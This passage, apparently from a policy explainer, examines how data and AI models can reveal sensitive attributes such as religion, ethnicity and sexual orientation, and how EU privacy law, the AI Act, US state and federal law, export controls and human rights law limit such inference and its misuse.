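In 2025, American investigators looking for the administrator of child abuse sites used a warrant to seek user data from OpenAI. They knew some of the suspect's ChatGPT prompts but not the suspect's name, as Stanford CIS (2025), a law and technology centre, explains. Their aim was legitimate, but a religious police force could use the same method to find everyone who asked how to leave Islam. OpenAI would probably refuse, since its policy requires requests to be consistent with international human rights norms (OpenAI,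 2026), though that policy would not bind anyone else who obtained the chats.

### Discrimination that nobody can measure

Not recording an attribute also hides how people who have it are treated. France largely bars the state and employers from recording ethnicity. In 2007 its Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use objective facts such as birthplace, but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. By contrast, Britain's census has asked about ethnic group since 1991, and the American census asks about race.

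This difference affected what each country could learn about deaths in the first wave of Covid-19. Britain's statistics office linked death records to the 2011 census and found that Black men in England and Wales were 4.2 times as likely to die of the disease as white men of the same age. French statisticians could compare only birthplaces. They found that deaths in March and April 2020 rose from the same months in 2019 by 22% among people born in France and by 114% among those born in sub-Saharan Africa. The gap was a clear warning, but the figures could not show how deaths changed among the French-born children of African immigrants, who were counted with everyone else born in France.

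France can still detect some discrimination without recording anyone's ethnicity. In a large experiment that the labour ministry published in 2021, researchers sent employers pairs of similar fictitious job applications. Those with North African names were about a third less likely to get a reply. Such tests reveal bias in hiring, but they don't show whether a particular firm pays its staff unequally.

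Fairness audits can fill this gap by inferring ethnicity. US law generally forbids lenders from recording race for car loans but requires it for mortgages. An auditor can estimate each borrower's chance of being Black from their surname and address, then use it to weight their markup in the averages. Suppose four borrowers pay markups of 1.0, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.2 percentage points, and their chances of being Black are 10%, 20%, 80% and 90%. The weighted average is 1.96 points for Black borrowers and 1.24 for the others, so the auditor can estimate a difference of 0.72 points without labelling anyone's race. In 2013, US regulators used estimates of this kind in a case against the lender Ally, which agreed to pay $98 million.

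Errors in estimating borrowers' race can bias the audit. Random errors make the gap in loan prices between Black and white borrowers look smaller. But the usual surname method most often misses Black people in rich areas, and counting them as white makes the gap look larger if they also get cheaper loans. The auditor should delete the individual estimates once the averages are ready, because with names attached they are a register of people by race.

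Sexual orientation is harder to infer, and health ministries need to know how many gay men live in a city to plan HIV care for them. They could estimate the number with randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s. Each man secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and says "yes" if it lands tails. If a share p of the men are gay, the share who say "yes" is 0.5 + 0.5p. When 5,300 of 10,000 men say "yes", the estimate for p is 6%, give or take about two points. Only about 11% of the men who said "yes" are gay, so a stolen answer proves very little. But police who act on suspicion would still have 5,300 suspects, so the survey should also leave out names.

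Measuring a group usually requires only a sample without names, but enforcing a quota or compensating particular victims requires knowing who belongs to the group, which still conflicts with protecting its members.

### What deletion still prevents

Deleting a field protects people less as models get better at inferring it from the remaining fields. A voter roll without religion still includes surnames, and a model can already identify most Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon from their surnames. Deleting a record also doesn't remove copies of it or what friends have posted.

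Removing the field can also shift the danger onto people who don't have the attribute, if a state is determined to guess who does. In the earlier example of a million adults, a complete register would list the 50,000 people who have the attribute. The classifier would miss 5,000 of them and wrongly flag 95,000 others.

Deleting records protects people more when it removes the material a model would use to infer the attribute. This matters most for attributes that names don't reveal, such as loss of faith or sexual orientation, where a few messages may be the only evidence. Once those messages are deleted, a later model can only guess from the base rate, and a prosecutor can't use them in court.

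## What the law forbids

The EU's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, which includes personal data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. It also covers genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Processing includes almost anything a company can do with data, from collecting it to passing it on.

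The ban has ten exceptions. For example, a company may process such data if the person explicitly consents or has "manifestly made public" the data, and a government may pass a law that allows processing for a substantial public interest. Processing the data without an exception can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Attributes that someone could deduce

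Whether Article 9 covers inference depends on the word "revealing". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that word in a case from Lithuania, where people in public service and heads of bodies that received public money had to declare their private interests, including the name of their spouse, cohabitee or partner. The state published these declarations online. The ethics commission sanctioned one person who refused to file.

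In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the court ruled that the partner's name was special category data because readers could use it to infer the person's sex life or sexual orientation. The form had no field for orientation, but readers could infer it from a man's name next to another man's. Article 9 therefore covers data that are "liable indirectly to reveal" a sensitive attribute, in the words of the ruling quoted by the law firm Matheson in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*.

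A year later, the CJEU applied this to behaviour in C-252/21. Meta recorded Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps and linked them to their accounts. The court held that this tracking falls under Article 9 whenever the visits reveal a sensitive attribute, even if the user typed nothing into the site. A man who opens a gay dating app has not "manifestly made public" that he did so. Clicking "Like" counts as making something public only if he explicitly chose, knowing what the settings meant, to show it to an unlimited number of people.

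The exception for public data also applies only to what people publish about themselves. A cousin who writes "Happy anniversary, you two!" under the film fan's post does not waive the fan's protection. In October 2024 the court went further in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned at a public panel discussion that he was gay. It ruled that his statement did not entitle Meta to collect other data about his sexual orientation from outside Facebook for advertising.

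### Wrong guesses and weak clues

Article 9 covers wrong inferences too. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A company that lists a man as gay therefore breaks the same rule whether he is gay or straight. In an October 2024 ruling, the court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else. So Article 9 still applies when a company's guess is only probable.

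The straight man can also demand to see the entry and have it corrected, but only if he finds out that it exists.

The court has not settled how weak a clue to a sensitive attribute can be and still count as special category data. A model that classifies voters as well as Gemini does can infer ethnicity from a surname, so a strict reading would make nearly every customer list special category data. In *The Omnibus Package of the EU Commission* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier objects to treating a food delivery to a psychiatric hospital like the health profiles that Meta or Google can build.

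Bouchaud and Ramaciotti see a similar dilemma in recommendation systems that learn users' politics without being designed to. If the law covers such systems, a great many of them are illegal. If it doesn't, a company can look up which internal numbers track politics, use them for targeting, and claim it never profiled anyone. When they removed the left-right direction from a model of X's recommendations, the recommendations stayed as relevant. But to find that direction, they had to infer the politics of many users. They suggest that a platform could avoid this by training its model to be unable to predict the leanings of politicians and parties, whose politics are public. Protecting secret apostates this way would require an equivalent set of public figures, which nobody has.

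Regulators have enforced Article 9 in clear cases. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU, fined Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing user data with advertisers, partly because using Grindr suggests a person's sexual orientation. In 2026 a Microsoft subsidiary received a record fine over sensitive Grindr data, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of the German news site netzpolitik.org.

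The GDPR binds companies established in the EU wherever their users live, and companies elsewhere if they sell to people in the EU or monitor them there. An Egyptian in Cairo therefore has rights under it against an app company in Berlin but not against the Cairo police. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activity, which might include a suspicious brother pasting his sister's messages into a chatbot.

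### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 a leaked European Commission draft would have largely undone the Lithuanian ruling by limiting Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" an attribute. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have stayed protected, but a pattern of visits to a clinic or a political website would not. Ruschemeier warned that every inference by an AI system would have fallen outside Article 9.

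The Commission dropped this change from the proposal it published on 19 November 2025 as part of its digital omnibus package. Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved", Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

The proposal still contained two new exceptions to Article 9, one for sensitive data left over in an AI system or its training data and one for biometric checks that confirm a person's claimed identity. The Commission also wanted to treat data as personal only for a holder who could realistically identify the person. This matters for data such as phone locations stored under an advertising identifier. Ruschemeier pointed out that a company unable to identify anyone could pass such data on outside the GDPR, without telling the people concerned. The buyer could then identify people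 from it, as The Pillar did with the priest's phone data.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They rejected the new definition of personal data but accepted changes to allow sensitive data in AI training and biometric verification, with added safeguards, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A June draft of their position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would have limited the AI exception to sensitive data that a developer had tried to keep out and that remained by accident. The exception excluded anything a user gives the system once it is in use, so it would not have let a chatbot company profile the film fan from his messages.

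None of this is law as of December 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that Parliament expects to agree its own in February. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that. Until they do, Article 9 and both judgments apply unchanged.

### The ban in the AI Act

The GDPR regulates what people do with data. The EU's AI Act also bans some systems outright, and Article 5(1)(g) bans certain systems that infer sensitive attributes. It has applied since 2 February 2025. For the ban to apply, a case must meet four conditions:

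1. Someone sells the system in the EU, puts it into service there for this purpose, or uses it. A vendor can therefore break the law before any customer has classified anyone.
2. The system works from biometric data, which the Act defines as the result of technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. Faces, voices and ways of walking qualify. Unlike in the GDPR, the data need not be capable of identifying the person.
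3. It categorises people individually. A camera that only estimates the make-up of a crowd, without assigning anyone to a group, does not do this.
4. It does so to work out someone's race, sexual orientation, sex life, religion, philosophical convictions, politics or membership of a trade union.

The list contains "race" but not "ethnic origin", which the GDPR names separately. A seller of Uyghur detectors might argue that the omission exempts its product, but a court would probably read "race" broadly, the way treaties against racial discrimination define it.

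The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data "in the area of law enforcement". The definition of a biometric categorisation system also excludes features that are a minor and technically necessary part of another commercial service. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices and the Act's preamble give examples of systems that are banned and systems that are not.

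| System | Banned? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Infers users' sexual orientation from the faces in their photographs to choose advertisements | Yes | Meets all four conditions |
| Claims to infer religion from faces or tattoos | Yes | The claim is enough, whether or not it works |
| Infers race from a voice | Yes | A voice is biometric |
| Sorts people by headscarves or crosses | No | Clothes and accessories are not biometric |
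| Sorts patients' pictures by skin colour to help diagnose cancer | No | Labels lawful medical data |
| Shows shoppers how a product would look on them | No | A minor part of a sale |

Most inferences a language model can make fall outside this ban. Suppose an employer in Brussels wants to avoid hiring Muslims. If it buys software that judges religion from applicants' faces, both the employer and the vendor break Article 5(1)(g). If it instead has a model read the applicants' posts, and the model infers from "before Maghrib" that one of them is Muslim, the article does not apply because the words of a post are not biometric data. The guidelines expressly exclude categorisation based on social media activity. Yet posts may well be better evidence of religion than faces, since nobody has shown that a face reveals religion.

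The employer would still violate Article 9 of the GDPR and the laws against discrimination in hiring. But a vendor that sells the text software and never processes the applicants' data may not violate either. That is the main practical difference between the two laws. The same may be true of a vendor that sells a headscarf detector.

The maximum fine for violating the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is whichever is lower. Each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined. In June 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone some obligations and ban apps that create fake nudes, but kept its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

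### Police and intelligence services

The exemptions matter most for bodies that can arrest people. The GDPR does not apply to police investigations. A separate EU directive lets police process special category data only where strictly necessary and under legal safeguards, and it forbids profiling that uses such data to discriminate. But each country writes its own law to implement the directive, and its police mostly decide first what is necessary.

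The law enforcement exception in Article 5(1)(g) is badly worded. Read alone, it could allow police to sort suspects by inferred religion. The Act's preamble supports a much narrower reading, since it mentions sorting pictures by hair or eye colour. The CJEU has not settled the matter.

National security is a wider gap. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. But the CJEU ruled in 2020 that EU law still applies when a state orders telecom companies to hand data to its intelligence services. An agency that collects the data itself is bound mainly by its national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

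In March 2025 the parliament of Hungary, an EU member state, banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. That software matches faces to names, so Article 5(1)(g) does not cover it, though other parts of the Act restrict live facial recognition. Well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, by the organisers' count, and police later said they would not penalise participants. The crowd's size probably protected the marchers at least as much as EU law did.

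### American privacy law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about twenty states have their own, and their treatment of inferences varies. California counts an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile, and in 2022 its attorney general concluded that people may ask to see such inferences. Colorado's rules generally require consent for "sensitive data inferences", which include inferences about religion and sexual orientation. Washington's health privacy law covers health information that an algorithm derives from other data, such as a pregnancy inferred from shopping.

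Many other states protect data that "reveals" a sensitive attribute, the same word the CJEU had to interpret. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued in StateScoop that if a company infers an attribute from data, the data has revealed it, so the raw data deserves extra protection too. This is close to the European reading, but American courts have not generally adopted it. Other experts in the same discussion wanted states to define personal data to clearly include inferences, and to let people delete or contest those inferences.

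These laws bind businesses and usually exempt publicly available information. They do not stop a police department from buying location data, so Paige Collings of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quoted by StateScoop, wants agencies to be required to get a warrant first. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, including freedom of religion, but it exempts authorised law enforcement activity.

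The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its general power against unfair business practices to fill part of the gap. In December 2024 it accused Gravy Analytics of selling sensitive information inferred from phone locations, including people's religious views. The settlement bars the company from selling data about visits to places such as clinics and churches, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

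### Data sales to hostile countries

Two federal measures restrict the sale of Americans' data abroad. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 prohibits selling bulk sensitive data about Americans to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to companies and people linked to them. It applies when the data sold within a year exceeds a set amount, such as biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 people or precise locations of more than 1,000 devices. The rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data.

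The Justice Department's rule does not include religion or sexual orientation among its categories, although a location history can reveal both. A 2024 statute, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, does list religion, along with race and ethnicity. It forbids data brokers from selling any amount of such data to four of the six countries. A list of 900 phones seen at mosques in Michigan would be too small for the rule to cover, but a broker who sold it to a Chinese state company would still violate the statute.

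Both measures aim to protect Americans and national security. They do not stop a broker from selling the locations of people in Cairo to a buyer in Cairo, and neither list of countries includes Egypt or Saudi Arabia. They also do not protect a Uyghur refugee in Germany, because they cover only data about people in the United States or American citizens and residents.

### Restrictions on Chinese surveillance companies

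In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. They included the region's police and eight companies, among them Hikvision, Dahua and Megvii. The department added more companies in later years. Anyone who wants to supply a listed organisation with American goods, or with foreign goods that contain enough American technology, needs a licence. The listing does not stop these companies from selling their own cameras to police in China. A separate law stopped US federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua equipment.

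The companies kept growing despite the restrictions. Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. In November 2019, a month after the listing, IPVM found Hikvision still advertising a camera with ethnicity detection. Hikvision withdrew the advertisement after IPVM asked about it, so publicity seems to have worked faster than the licence requirement. C4ADS found that Xinjiang kept buying surveillance equipment and that American technology still reached the region.

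In 2023 the United States also listed five Hikvision subsidiaries that ran police projects in Xinjiang, including those in Pishan and Moyu counties. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that Hikvision was withdrawing from these contracts, possibly in response to the sanctions. But someone else can operate the cameras, and no report shows that police switched them off.

It is hard to say what would have happened without the restrictions. They may have raised costs, slowed purchases of advanced chips, or deterred foreign companies from joining such projects, but no study shows that they led to fewer detentions. China's own industry could replace much of what the restrictions cut off. A smaller country with no camera or chip makers could not do this as easily, so the Chinese case is a poor guide to how export controls would affect Mali or Niger.

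### Human rights law and the companies that sell these systems

International human rights law applies to the persecuting states themselves. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy and religious freedom and forbids discrimination. In 1994 the UN committee that monitors it found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the right to privacy, and Australia overrode the ban with a federal law. Egypt, Mali and Niger have all ratified the covenant, but the committee cannot force them to obey it. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has done neither.

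The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments, but it too relies on states to carry them out. In 2023 it found Russia responsible for the detention and torture of Maxim Lapunov, a gay man caught in the Chechen purge, and ordered compensation. Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, the year before and no longer carries out the court's judgments. Lapunov did get an official finding of what happened to him, which could help other victims who seek asylum.

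Companies have weaker duties. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, a company should find out how its products could harm people, act to prevent that harm, and offer a remedy if it contributed to it. For a vendor of face-analysis software, this would mean asking why a police force wants an "ethnicity" field and refusing the sale if the intended use would harm people. The principles are not binding, so a vendor faces no penalty for ignoring them.

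Under a 2021 EU regulation, a company needs a licence to export surveillance technology if the authorities warn it that the buyer may use the goods for internal repression. A company that discovers this itself must report it. But the rule covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance, so it may not cover an ordinary camera or a language model that can also classify names. The AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because it bans selling the systems it prohibits within the EU but doesn't clearly ban exporting them.

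Executives can also face criminal charges. In 2021 French judges charged the company Amesys and some of its managers with complicity in torture over an internet monitoring system sold to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya in 2007. The charges came ten years after Gaddafi's death, too late to protect the people the system had exposed, but they may make other managers wary of similar contracts.

### States that will not obey

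None of these privacy laws will deter a government willing to imprison people for being gay from using its own records. It can exempt its police or change the law, and its judges may never question either step. No European or American law can stop an official in Xinjiang from reading the ethnicity on an identity card, or recall a model that a ministry has already downloaded.

But a persecuting state often depends on companies that do have to obey the law. The Egyptian police don't run the dating apps on which they look for gay men, and a small country's intelligence service may have to buy location data, face-analysis software and cloud computing abroad. Laws in other countries can cut off these supplies or make them more expensive. The GDPR can also help a company resist a foreign court's order to hand over data. Under Article 48, such an order is not a ground for doing so unless an international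 agreement supports it. A company in Berlin can use this to refuse a request from Cairo, though refusing would be harder if it had employees there whom the police could arrest.

A ban on sales works best when there are few suppliers and most are in countries that enforce it. It works poorly for language models that anyone can download and for data that has already been sold several times. It also depends on the suppliers' governments, which may regard the persecuting state as an ally. Bangladesh gave Myanmar data on the Rohingya through an official procedure, so such a ban would not have applied.

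Domestic law matters because a government that is not hostile now may become so. The US census confidentiality law kept names from investigators for more than two years, but Congress changed it within months of Pearl Harbor, when Japanese Americans most needed its protection. A law that forbids agencies to combine or search records can therefore delay misuse and force a public decision, but a later majority can repeal it. If the law instead stops agencies from creating the records, a hostile government would have to collect the information from people who by then have reason to lie.
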